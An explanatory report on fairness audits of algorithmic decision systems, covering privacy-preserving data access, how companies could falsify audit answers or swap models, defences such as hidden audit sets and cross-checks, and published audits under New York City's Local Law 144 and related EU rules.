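Companies have reasons to resist handing over their records, which describe real people and often include their race or health. A company may also fear that outsiders will copy its model or learn to game it. Zaccour and colleagues reply that financial audits are routine despite similar risks. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give auditors all relevant data and addresses privacy when the results are published. Under that law, a company must justify restricting access and cannot refuse on commercial grounds alone.

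An audit of demographic parity needs only each applicant's group and the decision, which may be less than companies fear. Tests that compare whole records also need each applicant's other details, so letting the auditor draw the sample can reduce what the company has to reveal.

A company could go further and publish only totals. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The Institute used only tables that compared past decisions with true outcomes for each group. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the Institute's analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

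Zaccour and colleagues tested whether such tables remain accurate under differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to hide whether any individual is in the data. A lower value of the parameter ε means more noise and stronger protection. For 1,000 people, the estimates were reliable when ε was about 0.5 or more. At 0.5, the noise changes each count by an average of two people. For more than 5,000 people, an ε of 0.05 was enough, with an average change of 20. Totals that cover every decision also prevent the company from choosing which cases to include. However, somebody still has to check that the company counted honestly, and an auditor cannot use the totals to investigate why a disparity arose.

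Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones, are a riskier substitute. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes that a platform generate a privacy-protected dataset from its own records and release it to the auditor, who then measures fairness without querying the platform's model. But when Zaccour and colleagues tried four existing generators, the data from all four understated the disparities, and the data from one consistently indicated parity even when the real gap was large. P2NIA may perform better than those generators, but the platform chooses the input records, so an auditor would still have to establish that they were complete.

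Cryptography offers a way to keep the records secret while taking the choice of cases away from the company. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, propose such a scheme for bank supervision. It has four steps:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its full pool of records, at the same time as its regular regulatory filings. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: it reveals nothing, but the bank cannot change the contents later.
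2. The examiner issues a random number derived from a public source that neither side controls, on a date fixed in advance so that the examiner cannot wait for a convenient number.
3. The number determines which cases the bank must use.
4. The bank computes the parity gap on those cases and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the result is correct without revealing the records or the model.

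Uddin and colleagues demonstrated the last step on 32,768 real mortgage applications from 2022, with a simple four-feature model. They split the cases into 32 batches, and each proof took less than four seconds. The proved gap was within 0.0029 of the true value in the held-out data.

The researchers have not yet built the parts that prevent a biased selection. Their demonstration used a fixed, published string instead of the random number, and a dataset that they held themselves, without committing to the pool beforehand. It also did not include a proof that the number had determined which cases were selected. More generally, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that many cryptographic fairness proofs guarantee a result only for the audited dataset, and that the result carries over to new cases only if the test data are independent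 of the model.

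## What can an auditor establish when the company knows which cases are being tested?

Even if the auditor draws the cases at random, the company supplies the answers. It usually knows which cases the auditor is testing because, as Godinot and colleagues point out, regulators tend to announce their audits or are easy to recognise. The company can then give false answers during the audit. It can also answer with a fair model and later switch to another, keeping its answers the same only for the cases the auditor checked.

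### How few false answers are enough?

Suppose an auditor tests 200 people from each of two groups. Each false answer moves one group's acceptance rate, and therefore the parity gap, by 1/200, or half a percentage point. Godinot and colleagues turn this into a general bound:

false answers needed ≥ (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

With these 400 balanced queries, 200 per group, a company whose gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01 needs only 0.01 × 200 = 2 false answers to pass. Deception is easier when one group is small, because each false answer changes that group's rate by more. If the smaller group has 40 of the 400 people, hiding an excess of 0.10 takes four false answers, compared with 20 when the groups are balanced.

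An auditor can look for false answers by mixing in verification cases, for which the auditor already knows the correct answer. One contradiction is enough to expose the company. With k verification cases:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × share of answers that are false)^k

The effectiveness of the verification cases, q, is the probability that the company fails to recognise one. The table uses q = 0.8 and an audit set of 400.

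| Excess gap to hide | Smaller group | False answers | Detection with 5 verification cases | Detection with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 40 | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 200 | 20 | 18% | 87% |
| 0.10 | 40 | 4 | 4% | 33% |

Verification cases therefore work best against large disparities between large groups. The auditor would need about 750 verification cases to catch the two false answers in the first row with 95% probability, which is more cases than the audit set contains.

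The formula also assumes that the auditor knows how the system really treats these people. Records of what later happened to them are a poor substitute. Godinot and colleagues' models for the COMPAS reoffending data were right about two-thirds of the time, so an honest company's answers would contradict such records in about a third of cases. A better source is the public version of the service, if the auditor can use it without the company noticing.

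### What can change after the audit?

*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) studies a company that answers every query truthfully and then replaces its model. The new model must give the same answers for the audited people, since the auditor could ask about them again, but it can treat everyone else differently.

Suppose there are two groups of 500, and the system accepts 60% of group A and 50% of group B. To widen the gap as far as possible, the company would accept the 200 rejected members of group A and reject the 250 accepted members of group B. That would mean changing 450 decisions, and an audit of 100 people can block at most 100 of those changes. The gap can therefore rise by at least:

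(450 − 100) / 500 = 0.70

The gap would go from 0.10 to 0.80 even if the auditor picked the best possible 100 people, all of them among the 450. A real auditor does not know in advance who these people are, and a sample made up only of them would badly misstate the current gap. A balanced sample that matches the system's acceptance rates would contain 20 rejected members of group A and 25 accepted members of group B, so it would block only 45 changes, and the gap could rise to 0.91.

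Verma and colleagues' own formula for balanced samples that estimate the gap correctly gives 0.79 here. The figure is slightly lower because the formula uses only the size of the gap, so it allows samples in which the gap favours the wrong group.

An earlier result explains why a cleverer choice of cases doesn't solve the problem. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions. The answer for one applicant then gives no information about any other. Count the gap as positive if it favours group A and negative if it favours group B, so that it can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. After the audit, the range of gaps that the company could still produce has a width of:

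2 − share of group A audited − share of group B audited

The width of the range depends only on how many people the auditor checks in each group, so no strategy can do better than random sampling with the right proportions. In the example, the representative sample covers 10% of each group and leaves a range 1.8 wide, from −0.89 to 0.91. If the auditor instead checks 100 rejected members of group A, the range is still 1.8 wide but runs from −1 to 0.80. This lowers the largest possible gap in favour of group A but raises the largest possible gap in favour of group B.

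The same limit applies when the auditor does not know what kind of model the company uses, because any pattern of decisions is then possible.

These are worst cases, because Verma and colleagues assume that the company's model has unlimited capacity and that the company wants the largest possible disparity. Few lenders would want to approve 96% of one group and 5% of another, regardless of their ability to repay. A more plausible danger is that a company shows the auditor a fair model and then returns to a more profitable one. The 2024 paper notes that large models can often fit arbitrary answers on some cases and remain accurate on the rest, which is what this deception requires.

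Both papers also tested real models. Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression or small neural network that still gave the same answers on the audited cases. The increases in bias were always smaller than the bounds. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the bias could change little once the audit covered more than about 50 people.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues compared 500 configurations of four types of model, with audits of 10% of the data. Simple linear models could be manipulated very little on the two larger datasets. The most flexible models came close to the theoretical maximum of manipulability on two of the three datasets. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask what type of model a company uses, even if the company will not hand over the model itself.

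The bounds also apply only to a single audit. A second audit with a new random sample of 100 people would almost certainly expose a gap of 0.91, unless the company switched back to the fair model when that audit began.

### Can better questions pin a model down?

If the company's model is simple enough, a few answers can determine the rest. Suppose a system accepts everyone whose test score is at or above a fixed cutoff, and scores run from 1 to 1,000. An auditor can find the cutoff with ten queries by asking about the middle score and then halving the remaining range each time. After that, the company can't change any decision without breaking its own rule or contradicting an earlier answer.

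Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, extend this idea to any finite collection of models. The auditor must know the collection and also how the applicants' characteristics are distributed in each group. Their optimal method works as follows:

1. Keep a list of every model in the collection that matches all the answers so far.
2. Find the highest and lowest parity gap among these models. If they differ by no more than 2ε, report the midpoint and stop.
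3. Otherwise, ask about the case that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case, and return to the first step.

Any replacement model that comes from the same collection and gives the same answers on the audited cases was still on the list at the end, so its gap is within ε of the reported figure. Yan and Zhang call such an estimate manipulation-proof. Ordinary random sampling does not provide this guarantee, even when it measures the current gap accurately. In their example, the auditor samples half of one group, and the company can then move the gap by up to 0.5 by changing its decisions on the other half.

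Choosing queries adaptively can greatly reduce the number needed to audit a simple model. An auditor who samples at random needs on the order of 1/ε² queries for an error of ε, or 10,000 for an error of 0.01. Under favourable conditions, an auditor who chooses queries adaptively can learn a linear model with d features in about d × log(1/ε) queries, or about 46 for ten features at the same error. Both figures ignore constants. Adaptive querying has limits even when nobody is cheating, and *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a minimum number of queries for comparisons across several groups.

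The optimal method is impractical for large collections because choosing the best next query is computationally intractable. Yan and Zhang offer a faster randomised method that needs nearly as few queries, but the auditor has to train many models of the same type as the company's. They tested it only with linear models on small datasets, according to Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues.

The guarantee depends on the company describing its model truthfully. If a company declares a linear model and then adds a list of exceptions, its model is no longer in the collection the guarantee covers. Someone must also be able to check that the system customers use gives the answers recorded in the audit. If the auditor can only repeat the questions through a special audit interface, the company can keep the fair model there indefinitely while customers get a different one.

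### Checking answers against outside knowledge

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) gives the auditor a dataset of cases with known true outcomes. The company's answers must satisfy demographic parity and disagree with the known outcomes no more often than a threshold allows. Unlike a disagreement on a verification case, a single disagreement here does not prove manipulation, because an honest company's model also makes mistakes.

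This offers no protection if the company knows the dataset and the threshold. The company can then look for answers that pass both tests, and such answers must exist, or no company could pass the audit. Public benchmark datasets are therefore unsuitable for this kind of audit.

If the dataset is private, the company's best option is to equalise the acceptance rates with as few changes as possible. The auditor is more likely to notice this when the known outcomes are more unequal, because answers with equal rates must then depart further from them. If the known outcomes already satisfy demographic parity, equalising the answers moves them no further from those outcomes, and the auditor cannot detect the change.

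This creates a problem for honest companies, because one that had equalised its decisions might give the same answers as one that was lying. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that an honest company's model always stays within the threshold. An auditor could not rely on that assumption where the law or the company's own policy requires the company to depart from past outcomes.

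In their experiments, a dishonest company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. They then increased the audit's size from 100 to 5,000 cases and set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained. The unfairness the company could hide fell to zero in only one of four set-ups, where the model judged whether celebrities in photographs were smiling. That task is easy, so honest models make few mistakes and the threshold can be strict. In the other three, which involved another facial attribute and two models that predicted employment, the company could hide some unfairness even from the largest audits.

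Another approach is to compare the audit interface with the service that ordinary people use. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) prove that an auditor who has only the company's audit interface cannot detect false answers that satisfy the fairness test. With a second source, the auditor can detect them. The paper cites a case from the 2024 European Parliament elections, when researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's data interface for researchers and its public site.

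The two sources rarely match exactly. An audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for gender, while the public application form has only a name. The auditor can guess gender from the name, but wrong guesses will cause some mismatches even if the company is honest. The test counts the mismatches and raises an alarm if there are more than the error rate of these guesses can plausibly explain.

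The auditor has to estimate the error rate from an independent source, such as a census. If the company supplies the figure, it can overstate the error and pass off its false answers as noise. The audit also works only if the company does not recognise the auditor on its public site.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a system with an impact ratio of 0.24. The company raised the ratio to 0.8 on the audit interface by changing about 32% of women's rejections to acceptances. The auditor could make 750 queries and guessed gender from first names with 94.2% accuracy. The researchers report that 127 cross-checks detected the deception 70% of the time, and about 340 detected it every time. Each cross-check uses up part of the query budget, so running more of them improves detection but makes the fairness estimate less precise.

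The supporting formulas are less reliable. The formula for the share of rejections that a company must falsify gives a negative number at every possible acceptance rate. The detection formula implies that 127 cross-checks would catch a 32% rate almost every time, not 70% of the time.

Checking against a second source is good at exposing a very unequal system presented as fair, but much weaker against a company that only just fails the threshold. In the earlier interview example, turning two of group B's 70 rejections into acceptances was enough to reach a ratio of 0.80. That is about 3% of the rejections, which is lower than the 5.8% error rate of the guesses about gender. By the paper's detection formula, an auditor making 127 cross-checks would detect changes at that rate only about a quarter of the time.

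### Does it help to hide which cases count?

Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose to keep the audited cases secret. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate cases, and the company records its answer for each.
2. The auditor picks the audit set at random from the candidates and retrieves those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the company which entries the auditor reads. The auditor learns nothing about the other answers.
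3. The auditor computes the parity gap on the retrieved answers.

The company can also commit to its recorded answers in advance, so that it cannot alter them once the auditor starts reading. Retrieval is fast, taking about a millisecond per entry from a 128-kilobyte database and about 0.12 seconds from a one-gigabyte database.

Because the company cannot adjust its answers to the particular audit set, it has to falsify answers throughout the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues' main theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

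changes = (true gap − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group among the candidates

margin = √(2 ln(4/δ) / size of the smaller group in the audit set)

The margin protects the company against an unlucky sample. Suppose there are 2,000 candidates, the auditor reads 400, both sets are balanced, and the company again has an excess gap of 0.01. For a 95% chance of passing, the company needs a margin of 0.209 and must make about 219 changes. With five verification cases at an effectiveness of 0.8, the auditor would detect the changes about 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit.

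Parts of the paper treat this number as a minimum, but the theorem proves only that it is sufficient. A company that accepts roughly even odds can reduce the gap among the candidates to the tolerance. That takes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 changes, or 0.5% of the answers. Two false answers among 400 are also 0.5%, so the chance of detection is the same as in the ordinary audit.

Even a 95% chance of passing takes fewer changes than the theorem suggests. If acceptance rates are near 50% and the tolerance is 0.10, a standard approximation gives about 84 changes.

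| Audit and company's aim | False answers | Share of answers | Detection with 5 verification cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit, certain to pass | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hidden set, even odds | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hidden set, 95% chance, direct estimate | 84 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 16% |
| Hidden set, 95% chance, theorem | 219 of 2,000 | 11% | 37% |

When the audit set is hidden, a company can no longer be sure of passing with two false answers. But much of the uncertainty this creates also affects honest companies. With a tolerance of 0.05 and acceptance rates near 50%, a system with no gap among the 2,000 candidates would fail about a quarter of the time, because the auditor reads only 400 answers. Under the same conditions, a dishonest company could not reach a 95% chance of passing, however many answers it changed. The theorem's condition for a 95% chance cannot be met at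 any tolerance below about 0.21.

Godinot and colleagues tested seven combinations of dataset and protected characteristic, with a company that wanted to hide half its gap and pass 80% of the time. Hiding the audit set from the company roughly doubled the chance of detection. With 50 verification cases, the chance rose from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in a dataset of hateful posts, where the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up 8% of the cases.

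The doubling follows from how Godinot and colleagues set up the comparison. The reported figures imply that the theorem's condition could not be met in any of the seven combinations. In such cases, they assume that the company closes its entire gap among the candidates, whereas in the ordinary audit it closes only half. Closing twice as much of the gap means falsifying twice the share of answers. A company that accepted even odds would have closed only half in both audits, and hiding the set would not have improved detection.

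A larger candidate set would not change this, because it increases the number of false answers but not their share, and detection by verification cases depends on the share. The company also knows all the candidates, so it can still treat them differently from its customers. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a stronger option, in which the company runs its model on encrypted cases that it cannot read, but they consider this too slow and restrictive for most uses at present.

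### Proving that the answers came from the model

Zero-knowledge proofs, like those in the scheme for bank supervision, can rule out some false answers. The company commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each answer. To report a rejected applicant as accepted, the company would have to commit to a model that accepts that applicant.

The proof doesn't show that the company uses the same model for its customers. A dishonest company could commit to a fair model for the audit and run another one elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues describe a 2025 protocol by Franzese and others that addresses this by certifying fairness on the data a system receives while in use. Someone must still ensure that every real decision goes through the certified system. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) points out that the inputs can also be false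 in a scheme where several parties jointly compute a fairness measure. The proofs show that the parties followed the procedure, but not that the numbers they entered were the model's real answers.

Such proofs need the company's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation. The 2025 paper on prior knowledge describes them as awaiting adoption, and the paper on second sources adds that regulation does not currently support them. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer.

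### What if some of the auditors collude?

A single auditor may not have enough realistic cases. Hospitals, employers and civil-society groups each hold some, but they can't freely share patient records or job applications. Biswas and colleagues describe a method that lets them audit a system together without exchanging any cases. In each round, every auditor queries the system and shares four running totals: for each of the two groups, how many people it has tested and how many of them received the outcome in question. Adding up the totals gives the same parity gap as pooling all the cases.

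The method of Biswas and colleagues protects against auditors who secretly work for the company and invent their totals. It does not protect against false answers from the company itself, which they assume answers honestly because the queries come from private files and look like ordinary use.

Their defence compares each auditor's new figures with that auditor's own earlier ones. A suspicion score measures the largest deviation in standard deviations, up to a maximum of 8, and determines how much the new figures count:

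weight = 1 / (1 + suspicion score)²

A score of 1 reduces the weight to a quarter, and a score of 8 reduces it to about 1%. Comparing auditors with one another would be riskier, because an honest hospital with unusual patients might appear dishonest.

Biswas and colleagues tested this on language models used as classifiers, with 20 honest auditors, between one and 19 colluders, and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. On a dataset of biographies, the colluders made an unfair model pass in 97% of runs without the defence and 3% with it. When the median of the auditors' rates was used instead, the model passed in 24% of runs. The defence worked least well on a model with a gap of 6.3 points, just outside the tolerance, which passed in 9% of runs, and in 20% when there were 19 colluders.

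The simulated colluders kept adjusting their figures in response to the honest ones, which is what the defence is designed to detect. A colluder who submitted the same invented figures in every round would attract almost no suspicion. Biswas and colleagues reply that such a colluder gives up the flexibility needed to cancel out the honest reports, but a rough calculation suggests that it isn't needed. Honest figures fluctuate by chance, so the formula gives them an average weight of only about 0.2, while constant invented figures keep a weight close to 1. In the most unequal case, the model labelled 2.8% of men and 30% of women in health care as nurses. If all auditors test equal numbers of men and women, two such colluders among 22 auditors could bring this gap within the tolerance. A check for figures that are too regular would catch them, but they could add realistic noise. Each would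 then carry only the same weight as an honest auditor, but five colluders would be enough.

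## What have published fairness audits shown, and what have they left out?

Companies seldom publish their fairness audits, but New York City's Local Law 144 has changed that for hiring. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have the tools audited for bias every year and post a summary of the results on their websites.

### What the city requires

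The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires independent auditors of tools that select candidates to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. In the rule's sample audit, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men and 95 of 226 Black men, so Black men have an impact ratio of 0.81. Reporting the combinations shows when a tool selects all races at equal rates and both sexes at equal rates but selects, for example, Black women at a lower rate. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or any other characteristic.

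If a tool scores applicants, the auditor reports the share of each category that scored above the median. Many employers interview far fewer than half of applicants, so this measure can miss disparities in who gets an interview. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The employer interviews the 20 people with the highest scores, all of them men. The auditor reports an impact ratio of 1, although no woman gets an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed in *Local Law 144* that the measure can also fail on data from a real recruitment tool. The city chose the measure, so employers are not responsible for this weakness.

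An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give that category's selection rate and number of applicants, so readers could calculate the ratio from a complete summary. In the sample audit, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.79. The tool selected 7 of 17, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, which is a good statistical reason to omit it. But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small to measure, because the auditor must include a category of four people in a pool of 168 applicants but may leave out a category of 1,900 in a pool of 100,000.

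The audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of job. They may also limit the data to one region or period if the audit explains why.

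If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data not from real use. The department has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data, although the summary must explain where the data came from. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The audit has no pass mark, and an employer does not have to change anything after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

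### Who decides whether the law applies?

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to a tool's score and a recruiter's rating appears to fall outside the law, even if the score often decides who gets an interview. Two employers using the same model can therefore differ in whether they need an audit, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

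In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the 391 employers in the sample were companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Only 14 of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City had posted an audit.

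The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up email said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

The posted audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Selective posting could explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get good results. If all 40 post their results but only six of the other 60 post theirs, 87% of the posted audits will be good.

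There is some evidence that employers do this deliberately. Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also identified an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. Employers have a financial motive to withhold audits. A posted audit could help someone bringing a discrimination case, and such a case can cost much more than the fines under the law, which reach at most $547,500 a year, according to Wright and colleagues.

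This practice extends the choice of which cases to disclose to whole audits. It is also the clearest sign of intent in the research on Local Law 144, but the evidence comes from auditors' accounts of unnamed clients and does not show how common the practice is.

Enforcement has done little to expose it. The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. In addition, 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

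The 17 problems included ones with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and where employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out such audits. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. However, it declined to start looking for violations that no one had complained about, and applicants can't easily complain about an audit if they don't know one is required.

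### What the posted audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of the audits themselves, *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This differs from the earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386 mostly because it counts audits instead of ratios. A full audit has 23 categories: two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially in small categories. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from a comparison by sex alone.

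About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores have no connection with the tool, so with enough applicants the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the tool treats people. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Both audits failed in the choice of answers given to the auditor, because those answers did not come from the tool's real use. This is possible because the department chose not to set requirements for test data. The study contains no evidence that anyone intended to deceive.

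Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies on tools made by HireVue, a large vendor of hiring software, appeared to contain results from the same underlying analysis. The rules allow audits to pool data from several employers, but pooling changes whose outcomes the auditor compares. An applicant to one company may learn mainly how the tool treated applicants to the others.

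**Missing people.** In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. For each group, they assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to it, and then that the tool had either rejected or selected all of them:

lowest possible rate = selected / (applicants + missing)

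highest possible rate = (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing)

In the city's sample audit, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84, but another 250 applicants had an unknown race or sex. Depending on how many of them were Black and how many of those were selected, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 66%, and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Under the same worst-case calculation, 70% of the published ratios might be below 0.8. That share falls to 28% if the missing applicants belong to each group in the same proportions as the known ones.

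Missing records have the same effect as choosing which cases to disclose, but here data are often missing because applicants prefer not to state their race or sex, or because employers do not ask. The department forbids auditors from guessing the missing answers.

Employers also omitted some small groups, which the 2% rule allows. In the audits Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the impact ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

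Other faults look like carelessness. In 54% of the audits, some impact ratios were above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Some tables gave selection rates that did not match their own counts. Even the city's sample audit has inconsistent figures. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, while its table by race and sex lists 395, with 172 selected. The 13 additional applicants would have to account for 32 additional selections, which is impossible.

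### What separate figures can reveal

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a pooled audit can hide. It uses 4.2 million real applications from pymetrics, a company whose software assessed applicants through online games and recommended some of them to employers. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, before the city began enforcing its law.

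When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, every racial group had an impact ratio above 0.8. They then tested each position separately and recorded adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Because they tested hundreds of positions, they also applied a correction that limits the share of false alarms.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
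|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, a much larger share than 10.6%. One likely reason is that a significance test detects a disparity more easily when many people apply. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

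Grouping the positions by occupation hid nearly all of these disparities. The ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, though they say this may contradict the city's guidance on pooling.

The study provides no evidence that pymetrics pooled its results to mislead anyone. The company had earlier published pooled figures, but it also tried to remove bias from each model, and it gave the researchers its data with no right to veto their findings. The results are limited because only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and because the outcome studied was the software's recommendation, not the employer's decision.

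An audit in Barcelona covered other parts of the hiring process as well as the software. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 records from the city's employment agency, whose staff use a commercial platform to find and shortlist candidates. Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. But for jobs with mid-level salaries, the agency shortlisted women at 79% of the men's rate. The gender gap in shortlisting also fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of a single year could have given a very different impression.

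The Barcelona records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the records with official labour statistics, much as the US Supreme Court compared Hazelwood's teachers with the local labour market. The agency kept no record of the candidates the platform left out of its search results, and neither the agency nor the auditor could see how the platform ranked people.

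The audit cannot show that the agency treated equally qualified people differently, because the data did not include qualifications or work experience. About a quarter of the records also lacked the candidate's gender. The audit does show disparities that a Local Law 144 audit could miss, because they may come from staff decisions or from who enters the system.

### Disputes over HireVue and Meta

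Bommasani and colleagues report that more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies had adopted HireVue's software as of May 2023. In January 2021, HireVue announced the results of an audit by the outside firm O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, and cited them as support for the fairness of its assessments. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who had read the audit, objected in Fast Company that it covered only one narrow use of the software. The audit did not examine the facial analysis that critics had attacked and that HireVue said it had dropped. Applicants may learn little about one product from an audit of another, even if the audit is sound. The dispute was over which cases the audit covered and how the company described them, and the audit's narrow scope does not by itself prove an intention to mislead.

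A 2025 Reuters report offers stronger evidence of intent. It described how Meta deleted the scam advertisements that Japanese regulators were likely to find when they searched its public advertisement library. According to Godinot and colleagues, deleting only what those searches turned up helped Meta avoid a regulatory crackdown and spared it the cost of verifying advertisers systematically.

By deleting advertisements, Meta had influenced which cases the regulators would see in the library. Everything they saw could have been accurate, but the searches no longer gave a fair picture of how many scams remained elsewhere.

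In a separate case, Meta reached a settlement in 2022 with the US Justice Department, which had accused it of discriminating in the delivery of housing advertisements. Meta agreed to build a system that reduces "variance", the settlement's term for the difference between the mix of people who see an advertisement and the mix of people eligible to see it. An outside reviewer checks whether Meta meets its targets.

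In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with real advertisements. The variance fell, but the cost of reaching each person rose, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also showed that, under the settlement's measure, a company can reduce the variance without helping anyone. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an advertisement, and Meta shows it 600 times to men and 400 times to women. Cutting the men's figure to 400 would remove the disparity without showing the advertisement to any more women.

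The measure counts how often people see an advertisement, not how many different people see it, so repeated views by the same person can count toward Meta's targets. Both sides agreed to these terms, so Meta could meet its targets this way without being dishonest. A reader who saw only the falling variance would not know that the advertisements were reaching fewer people.

### What European law requires

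The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems used in hiring as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, allow for human oversight and monitor the systems after release. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but Galdón-Clavell reports that a package of changes agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline to December 2, 2027. Until then, European job applicants will have no published audits under the Act.

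Even after that date, the Act will not require providers of hiring systems to publish selection rates by group, as New York's tables do. Providers will generally assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. The Act may still improve internal testing, but applicants will see little of it.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires outside audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that these audits cover very large online platforms and examine whether they comply with the Act. Each platform must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential information. The Act requires platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to face discrimination, but it does not prescribe a parity gap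 or impact ratio. It also does not cover an ordinary employer's hiring software.
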